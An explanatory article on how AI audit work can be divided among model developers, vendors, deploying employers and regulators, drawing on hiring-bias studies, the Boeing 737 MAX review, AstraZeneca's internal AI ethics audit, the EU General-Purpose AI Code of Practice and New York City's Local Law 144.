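# Dividing AI audits among developers, deployers and regulators: whether auditing frameworks can be fit for purpose

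## What an AI audit is, and who holds the evidence

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of an organisation that makes or uses one, against criteria fixed beforehand. Its conclusion should be one that others can rely on, such as a customer choosing a product or a regulator deciding whether to intervene. Accountants have audited company books in roughly the modern way since the nineteenth century, and food producers and aircraft makers are audited too. AI is awkward to audit because the system being checked seldom belongs to one organisation. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, another uses the product to make decisions about people, and a regulator has authority over some of them. An auditor can examine any one of these organisations competently and honestly and still be unable to tell whether the whole system works as it should. Whether auditing frameworks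 can be fit for purpose therefore depends a good deal on how they divide the work and what they require the organisations to show one another.

### Audit, assurance and testing

The usual formal definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ERA, the EU's railway agency, reproduces it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit, even in an internal audit, which an organisation conducts on itself. A product team that checks its own product is therefore doing quality control, not auditing. External auditors are either parties with an interest in the result, such as customers, or third parties with none.

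*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification, though people often use "audit" for any test of a model. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both, along with an organisation's records and practices, to assure somebody that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is a type of evaluation. If a developer reports that its model scores well on a benchmark of social bias, an auditor could use that score, but would have to ask who ran the benchmark, on which version of the model, whether the tasks resemble the decisions the model now helps to make, and what score would have counted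 as a failure.

Assurance is a wider term than audit. It means both justified confidence in a claim about a system and the work that produces that confidence, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, separate the two terms more sharply. They borrow from accounting, where they say an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also looks at the processes behind them. They reserve "audit" for checking outcomes, mostly after a system goes into use and mostly to find fault, and "assurance" for constructive work throughout the system's life, though they acknowledge that other authors call much of this work auditing. ISO's definition does not limit audits to outcomes either, and the wider usage suits a chain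 of organisations better because much of what an auditor needs to check there is procedure, such as who tests what and who tells whom.

An audit's reliability depends on what the auditor examined and what the auditor took on trust. Two auditors might both conclude that a recruitment tool treats men and women alike, but if one read the vendor's test report and the other reran the tests on the live product, the second has much stronger evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to show this difference. At higher levels, auditors assume less and check more claims directly, until they can rule out deception as well as error.

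According to the UK government, developers, deployers and outside specialists can all carry out AI audits. Managers may want an internal audit to find faults before customers do. Buyers, investors, insurers and regulators have more use for an external one. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off that recurs throughout the field. Internal auditors can access the data but have a conflict of interest, while external auditors don't have that conflict but often can't access the data.

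### A recruitment tool and the organisations behind it

An AI value chain is the set of organisations that together produce and use an AI system. In a simple example, a developer trains a large language model, a general-purpose model that can serve in many different products. A vendor builds a recruitment tool that sends each résumé to the model with instructions and turns the reply into a score. The deployer is an employer that buys the tool and screens applicants with it. A regulator oversees the employer or the vendor, depending on the law. EU law has its own names for these roles and attaches duties to each. The developer is upstream, near the making of the model, and the employer is downstream, near the people the system affects. This arrangement is ordinary, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a British trade association's account of government plans for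 the assurance market, observes that most organisations buy AI rather than build it.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model; the failures its own tests turned up | Training, built-in safeguards, the release of new versions | The vacancies, applicants and instructions the model meets in use |
| Vendor | How the tool instructs the model and computes a score | The instructions, the parts of the résumé the model reads, the choice of model | The model's training and inner workings; what recruiters do with the scores |
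| Employer | The job, the applicants, who got an interview | Whether to use the tool, where to set the cut-off, how recruiters use the scores | The model's known weaknesses; the vendor's design choices, unless the vendor discloses them |
| Regulator | The law, complaints, whatever the organisations report | Orders and penalties within its remit | Whatever nobody has to hand over; organisations outside its remit |

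The applicant, at the far end, typically sees an invitation or a rejection.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the same split in legal terms in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Regulation generally assumes that the organisation it holds responsible can foresee and control the risks of its activity. In an AI supply chain, the developer knows the model's limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use it, while the professional user understands the use but may not know the limitations. The firms in between adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

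Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the knowledge does not travel down the chain, and these call for different remedies. Firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality, and a contract or a disclosure rule could deal with that. But a firm may also be unaware that it has created a risk, and then it has nothing to disclose. Or the risk may come from the way one firm's component interacts with another's, and so not appear until somebody uses the system. Documents from upstream will not reveal this last kind of fault, so somebody has to test the assembled tool.

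Developers also need information from deployers. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that developers should tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers should report back on refinements and actual impacts. This exchange is more pressing when a model is modified. A vendor may fine-tune it by training it further on the vendor's own data, such as a record of past hiring decisions. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a firm making such changes may know too little about the underlying model to recognise the risks it adds, while the original developer cannot predict every change its customers will make. The changes can also undo safety features that the developer built in and tested.

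Experiments on hiring show that a model's bias can depend on choices made after the developer has finished. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and wrote twelve versions of each. The versions had identical work history, education and skills but differed in cues to gender and ethnicity, such as names, pronouns and gendered adjectives. Five language models assessed every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. When the models considered the entire profile, they gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in all ten pairings of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. In the lists of recommended jobs, the same models showed only a slight tilt towards management posts for men. Switching the role widened the salary gap in some models and narrowed it in others. The models included one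 as old as GPT-3.5, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold for current models. The sensitivity to set-up is more useful here, because a vendor decides the role, the instruction and the requested output. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. The two designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but a developer who wanted to certify a model as "unbiased in hiring" would have to specify the hiring tool.

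The vendor's remedies need the same scrutiny. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when they read Japanese-format résumés, and that deleting the candidate's name removed nearly all of the effect. Deleting names is a change to the product, so it would normally fall to the vendor rather than the developer or the employer. But in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés in a Singaporean setting and found that languages were enough to reveal ethnicity and that hobbies and activities hinted at gender, so bias could survive anonymisation. An auditor who confirmed only that the name filter worked would therefore learn rather little about the tool.

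*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer that relies on review by human recruiters as a safeguard is making a claim about its own staff, and the evidence for that claim is in the employer's records, which neither the developer nor the vendor can see.

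### Five tests of fitness for purpose

Since no party holds all the evidence, an audit framework for such a chain has to satisfy demands that an audit of one self-contained product might take for granted. Five seem essential:

1. The auditor examines the working system as well as its parts.
2. The auditor can reach the evidence.
3. The auditor is independent and works to a standard.
4. Somebody withdraws or renews the conclusion when the system changes.
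5. Somebody has to act on the result.

Some of these come from aviation, which has long had to certify machines assembled from many firms' components. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 AI audits concerned with how components fit together, identifies three conditions in aerospace certification. The auditors are independent and external. They follow a systematic, traceable process under a recognised standard. They also gather evidence at the level where a fault occurs, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. AI practice is far from meeting this last condition. The paper cites a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

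Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated function called MCAS forced their noses down. According to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*, an international review found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function". *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating a check of one component as if it settled the risk of the whole. Avoiding this error with the recruitment tool would mean running matched résumés through the finished product with the employer's settings, then following what recruiters do with the scores.

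The parts still matter, because a bad result from the whole tool does not show where the fault lies. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. This requirement is probably too strict for narrow claims. A well-designed test of the finished tool could show that it scored matched applicants alike last month, even if the model had never been audited. The requirement is much more persuasive for claims about how the tool will behave on untested inputs.

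Access should be tested separately from independence, because an independent auditor may still lack the evidence it needs. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to discover that scores differ between matched applicants, but explaining the difference may require the vendor's instructions, the developer's training records or the model's internals, and measuring its effect requires the employer's interview data. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators of leading models still had only black-box access in January 2026. The UK government reports that firms withhold information to protect confidentiality, because they put commercial delivery first, or because they do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some also fear that sharing too much would compromise security, since there is no agreement on what an auditor needs.

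The case for independent auditors draws on failures in other industries. Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, under authority delegated by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of the Boeing employees who were there to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management. Auditors from a separate company can also be compromised if they depend too heavily on a client's fees. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Standards address a different problem, which is that without an agreed pass mark, nobody can compare the conclusions of even honest auditors. When the UK government surveyed the market in 2025, such standards for AI were still under development, and no body accredited by the national accreditation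 service issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance. Standards also can't anticipate everything. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the international review of the aircraft, warned that as systems grow more complex, compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

The test about change comes from the same review. The 737 MAX was a modification of an older aircraft, so US rules required a new assessment only of the changed areas and the areas those changes affected. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, which worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, integration between systems, or the crew. MCAS began as a relatively benign function and became much more aggressive during development, as engineers adapted software written for high-speed turns to a low-speed problem. JATR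 members recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew.

A recruitment tool can change far more often than an airliner. The developer may release a new model version, the vendor may rewrite its instructions, and the employer may start using the tool for a different kind of job, all without telling one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests attaching a validity period to each conclusion and revisiting the conclusion when its assumptions no longer hold. When several organisations are involved, this works only if the auditor learns of changes, because otherwise the validity period is a guess about how long everything will stay the same.

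An audit produces evidence but does not itself correct faults. Kim and colleagues note that audits aim to hold organisations accountable but rarely succeed, partly because auditors concentrate on model outputs and learn little about the organisation around them. In a chain of developers and deployers, the party that finds a fault may also be unable to fix it. An employer who learns that its hiring tool marks down certain applicants can stop using it or complain to the vendor, but cannot retrain the model. The finding has to reach whoever can fix the fault, and someone, such as a regulator or a customer with a strong enough contract, has to be able to insist that they do so.

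## AstraZeneca: dividing audit work among teams inside one company

Some of the problems with auditing a chain of organisations also arise inside one large company, where one team builds an AI system, another uses it and a third checks both. The best-documented case is AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company that had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and decide which reports of side effects to read first. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI against its own ethics principles.

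In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published principles requiring AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Words like "fair" are too vague to audit a project against, so staff wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete aims, such as using robust, inclusive datasets. The research division's data office wrote a playbook on developing, testing and deploying AI. A new board reviewed high-risk uses, and an internal consultancy advised project teams and monitored how they governed their work. Within this structure, each business area set up its own arrangements.

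### An outside auditor with an inside audience

AstraZeneca commissioned the audit, and its internal audit function coordinated it. A leading professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, carried it out in the last quarter of 2021. Mökander and Floridi call the audit external because an outside firm conducted it, but it was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, who wanted to know how far the business had adopted the principles.

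The auditors examined the company's overall structures and processes, then looked in depth at selected projects that developed or used AI. For both, they relied on management, interviewing decision-makers and reading sample documents. They ran no technical tests and did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. This surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach, arguing that an audit of processes needs less access to proprietary data and can improve systems the company has yet to build. They accept that it cannot verify what effects a self-learning system has over time. Such an audit could establish that a team had a procedure for testing a recruitment tool for bias, but not whether the tool was biased.

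The researchers joined weekly meetings, including the sessions in which auditors questioned staff, and read working documents. They also interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each, some more than once, and took notes instead of recording.

The audit lasted 14 weeks. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion article with three AstraZeneca employees among its authors, reports that the audit took about 2,000 hours of staff time, in addition to the auditors' fee. That is roughly three or four people working full-time throughout, though Mökander and Floridi describe the audit as relatively light-touch. About four full-time staff also worked on putting AI governance into practice during 2020 and 2021.

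### Difficulties inside the firm

AstraZeneca had no list of its AI systems, which an audit ought to start from, and staff disagreed about what would belong on one. The internal audit function feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would impose new procedures on methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistical techniques.

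After what the companion article calls "countless meetings", the company settled on a list of examples instead of a strict definition. A statistical test a researcher ran during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that helped assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial was in scope because its result affected people. Staff then rated each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, according to the harm it could do and how far it acted without human judgement.

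This helped managers decide whether the principles applied to a given project, but it still did not produce an inventory. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select projects for in-depth review. That seems a more serious weakness than the study suggests. A business area might well put forward its best-documented projects without meaning to mislead anyone. The auditors had no full list from which to draw their own sample, so their findings may not hold for the other projects.

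Differences between the research and commercial divisions made uniform standards difficult. The research division built many of its own systems and had a central office to manage its data. The commercial division mostly used analytics software to support other work, and its analytics were scattered across the organisation. Researchers who worked with patient data tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of it in financial or contractual terms. A "high-risk" label could therefore mean different things in the two divisions.

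Mökander and Floridi suggest separating compliance assurance, which compares a system with laws and rules, from risk assurance, which uses open-ended questions to examine how the system works. They would make compliance checks uniform and adapt risk assurance to each business area. The companion article almost reverses this emphasis. Because laws differ between countries and sectors, Mökander and colleagues doubt that a multinational can always hold every unit to the same substantive rules, but they think every unit can undergo a common risk audit that leaves room for local answers. The two positions are compatible if all units answer the same questions and each has to justify its own answers. However, this makes units harder to compare, because a badly run unit with an articulate manager may come across much like a well-run one.

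Slow adoption was also an obstacle. AstraZeneca took over six months to formulate its principles and another year to embed them, and some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place.

To assess how well teams were doing, the auditors asked open questions instead of using yes-or-no checklists, which can turn an audit into box-ticking. They asked what rules governed the use of AI and what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, then followed up on the answers. Their metrics covered whether teams followed good software practice and had suitable safeguards. Mökander and Floridi report that the most fruitful moments were discussions between the company's experts and the auditors about how to measure a particular model's properties, and they conclude that metrics serve mainly to prompt such discussions. Using metrics this way is reasonable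 for a company trying to improve, but it is not much use to an outsider who needs to know whether a system passed.

The approaching audit changed behaviour. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed ways to show that they followed them, although several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention. The researchers did not try to measure whether any AI system worked better afterwards.

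### Systems from outside suppliers

Because the compliance document called for robust, inclusive datasets, the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. Teams that had trained a system themselves could answer, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data or processes behind systems from outside vendors. One employee who did not know what data was behind a particular system, and had tried unsuccessfully to get access to it, told the auditors to ask the external partner.

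If AstraZeneca, with an annual turnover of $26 billion, could not get the data by asking, smaller deployers will probably need more than a request. Mökander and Floridi recommend applying the same requirements to bought systems as to those built in-house, and writing them into procurement criteria and contracts. Otherwise managers may be tempted to send their riskier projects to suppliers, where the company's rules do not apply. Contracts should help, particularly if the buyer negotiates them before it depends on the product. But a contract binds only the supplier who signs it, and that supplier may have built its product on someone else's model.

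It is unclear how much of this applies to other companies. AstraZeneca is one company in an industry long used to regulation and sensitive data, so it had quality and safety procedures to build on. A firm without them would probably find the work harder. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university administered the money and the researchers declare their independence. The AstraZeneca staff who co-wrote the companion article had helped to run the programme it describes. Still, both articles include much that a company would be unlikely to advertise. The audit took place before businesses commonly built products on general-purpose language models, so the supplier problem is, if anything, more pressing now.

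### Four responsibilities for the most capable models

AstraZeneca's division of labour developed piecemeal. The EU has since set out a more explicit one for developers of the most capable models in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Under Commitment 8, a developer that signs the Code commits to defining four responsibilities and allocating them across the organisation.

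| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it | In smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | One board member |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product, and the managers under them | No separate rule |
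| Risk support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and keeping watch on it, including risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for that work, such as a chief risk officer | At least one member of the executive management |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board, or another independent body, whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit, with an internal audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board makes periodic assessments itself |

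Suppose a head of product wants to release a model and has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief risk officer's team helps to design the risk assessment and monitors how the product team carries it out. An internal auditor then checks whether the tests covered the version due for release and whether a bad result could have stopped the release, and reports the answers to the board. If the head of product also provided the assurance, they would be assessing their own decision while under pressure to meet a launch date. The chief risk officer would also be a poor choice, because they helped to build the process under review.

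This arrangement resembles a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promotes for companies in general. In this model, usually called *three lines of defense*, operational managers are the first line, risk specialists the second and internal auditors the third. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) explains that the third line assesses the work of the other two and reports shortcomings to the governing body, while keeping a high degree of independence from management. The Code's wording is less strict. It expressly bars the executive in charge of support and monitoring from also running the core business, but it assigns assurance only to "a relevant party" and gives examples. Readers have to infer the separation between owner and auditor from those examples and from the duty to report to the board. In smaller companies the board handles both oversight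 and assurance, so nobody independently checks its oversight.

Few developers had documented anything like the full arrangement by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Seven scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores are based only on the documents, so a company might have had an audit team that it did not mention. The EU's AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for these companies' models.

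The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) addresses how developers should interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification. That focus is understandable because the Code lets developers allocate them "as suitable" and mentions internal auditors only "if available". The report combines a legal reading of the text with practices from other safety-critical industries. It recommends implementation priorities for all three parts of the commitment (responsibilities, resources and risk culture) and provides a detailed checklist for the responsibilities. The checklist should make it easier to see whether a company has filled each role, but AstraZeneca's experience suggests that an auditor would still have to ask open questions to find out whether the person in the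 role has any influence.

### What outsiders can learn from an internal audit

Internal auditors can, in principle, see incident records, unreleased test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch, so they are well placed to check, before anything goes wrong, whether a company follows its own procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house teams, outsourced teams and mixed teams, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists, much as AstraZeneca did. In-house and mixed teams expose less of a company's sensitive information than full outsourcing does, but raise more doubts about independence. Findings about who may block a release stay accurate for some time because those rules change slowly, but evidence that a model's safeguards work can go out of date quickly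 as people find new ways around them. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly check of safeguards could be out of date for most of the year.

Outsiders usually see little of this work. Under the Code, a developer has to describe its allocation of responsibilities in a safety framework and notify the AI Office of that framework. It has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The internal audit team gives its assurance to the board. An outsider who knows only that a company has such a team does not know what the team examined, what it found or whether the board acted. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for these teams but also warns that senior management can capture them and that their value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise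 a bad practice.

A regulator can get further. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. But developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. An internal auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rule for when to stop testing, but somebody else may need to judge whether the rule was any good, which is one reason for outside audits of developers.

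The developer's auditors also have a limited view of the systems that other companies build on its models, because this part of the Code covers only the models. Developers should take foreseeable uses into account, but they have to document how a model fits into those systems only to the extent that they know.

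## New York City's hiring law: the employer must obtain the audit

AstraZeneca commissioned its own audit, and the results went to its own managers, whereas New York City requires employers that use AI in hiring to obtain a bias audit from an outsider every year and publish a summary of it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring tools. The duty falls entirely on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since examined the results closely.

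### What the employer has to do

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law applies to early screening as well as the final decision. The résumé-scoring tool described at the start would be covered if the employer made the score its main criterion for interviews, but perhaps not if the score was one consideration among several.

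An employer that uses such a tool for a New York job needs an audit less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Before using the tool, the employer has to post the date of the audit, the source of its data, the results for each group and the date it started using the tool. It also has to give at least ten business days' notice to candidates who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

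The vendor has none of these duties. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, allows a vendor to arrange an independent audit of its own tool but leaves the employer responsible for making sure that an audit took place. This is partly a matter of jurisdiction. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that a city has power over employers within its limits but not over software companies elsewhere. The law gives no role to the developer of a language model inside the tool. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts most of the duties for recruitment systems on the vendor.

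### Impact ratios without a pass mark

The audit has to include a small amount of arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the number of its members the tool selects, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

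Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This is a poor substitute when an employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview. The audit would not show this because it doesn't use the employer's cut-off.

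Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city did not adopt it. According to the department's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other laws prohibit discrimination. In one of the illustrative tables in the department's rule, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Local Law 144 alone would not stop an employer from posting that result and continuing to use the tool.

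This restraint has some merit, because ratios for small groups are unstable. In the rule's other worked example, which covers more than 2,500 applicants, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. A pass mark would have needed to account for sample size. But without any threshold or duty to investigate, the employer's obligation ends at publication, and the law depends on applicants, journalists or lawyers to act on the numbers. Illinois addressed the outcome more directly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice since January 2026.

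### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. These may come from several employers, which don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. The department's rule lets an employer rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it has also given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must then explain why and describe how the data was generated. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any requirements for test data.

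Pooling does solve a real problem. No employer has records of a tool it has yet to use, and a small firm may hire too few people for its own figures to mean much. The difficulty is that the combined result may not describe any of the employers in it. Take an invented case in which two employers use the same vendor's tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
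|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 100 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Both together | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

At employer A, women have an impact ratio of 0.60, far below four-fifths. Employer B slightly favors women and has four times as many applicants, so the ratio rises to 1.00 when the auditor combines the two employers' records. Employer A can post that ratio and still comply with the rule because it gave its records to the auditor.

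Employer A could hardly argue that it had too little data for its own audit. If men and women had equal chances there, a gap that wide among 200 applicants would arise by luck only about once in 250 times. Yet the rule expressly allows an employer with three years of statistically significant records to choose a pooled audit instead, provided it contributes those records. The rule also does not stop the employer from comparing the two results before it chooses.

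Pooling can also produce a gap that no individual employer has. If most women apply to an employer that rejects nearly everyone, and most men to one that accepts nearly everyone, the pooled rate for women will be lower than the rate for men even if each employer treats the sexes identically. In both cases the auditor would need to report each employer's figures separately, at least where the numbers are large enough.

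The city treats pooling as routine. In the rule's worked example of a selection tool, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor sends an independent auditor the records it has collected from multiple employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find that employers, vendors or auditors had published under the law up to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website. They also found identical results in different companies' reports, which they call silent duplicates. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools made by the vendor HireVue seemed to share underlying analyses. The researchers could not establish why, though pooling is a plausible reason. A job applicant reading JetBlue's report could not have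 known how far the results reflected JetBlue's own data.

### Why nobody can interpret a missing audit

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The data don't show that the employers with no audit on their websites, some 95% of the total, were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use the kind of tool the law covers. It may use one without having heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, which the rule permits, or have put the audit on a page the students missed. It may also have decided that its tool falls outside the law. This possibility causes the most trouble because the employer makes that decision itself,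 in private. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", a state in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Two employers could use the same tool with the same settings and have different legal duties. An employer that gives the tool's score half the weight in its decisions, and splits the rest between experience and a written test, needs an audit. An employer that weights all three equally does not, because the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion. Applicants cannot see these weights, which may not describe what recruiters do. Recruiters may simply follow the score, as participants often did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. An employer may sincerely believe that its recruiters decide, and on that basis exempt a tool that effectively makes the decisions.

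Employers can also be better off financially if they don't publish an audit, or don't commission one at all. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law could in theory cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit with poor ratios might help somebody to bring one. This makes the published audits hard to interpret. Across the unique reports in the study, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.80. Most hiring tools may meet the four-fifths rule, or employers with worse results may have withheld them, as Wright and colleagues suspect.

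The survey took place early, when auditing firms were scarce and some employers may not yet have adapted to the law. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and still found audits from only 31 organisations, some of them vendors. They found audits for roughly 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and compared this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison probably overstates the gap, since much of that software would not meet the city's definition, though outsiders can't determine how much.

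### Getting data from the vendor

Even employers that wanted a thorough audit had trouble obtaining one. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the new law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that a law so open to interpretation would let bad actors pick convenient data or comply in form only. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, but the difficulty with data is unsurprising given how the law is structured.

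The employer hires the auditor, but most employers lease their tools from vendors that train and maintain them. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or to the workings of the tool. Local Law 144 does not require the vendor to provide either. An employer that is an important customer may get an answer if it asks, but AstraZeneca's experience with its suppliers suggests that even a very large customer may not.

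An auditor can calculate impact ratios without knowing how the tool works, provided somebody supplies the outcomes and the applicants' sex and race. Without knowing this, however, the auditor usually can't tell the employer whom to press for a correction. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor is poorly placed to decide any of these if it has to negotiate access with a company that has no obligation to cooperate.

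It is easier for an employer to let the vendor organise the audit, because the vendor has the records, knows the tool and can spread the cost over its customers. But the vendor then chooses the auditor and assembles the data, and the audit is likely to pool data from several employers. Even an auditor that meets all the rule's conditions for independence may see only what the vendor has collected. The employer gets a document it can post but learns little about its own hiring.

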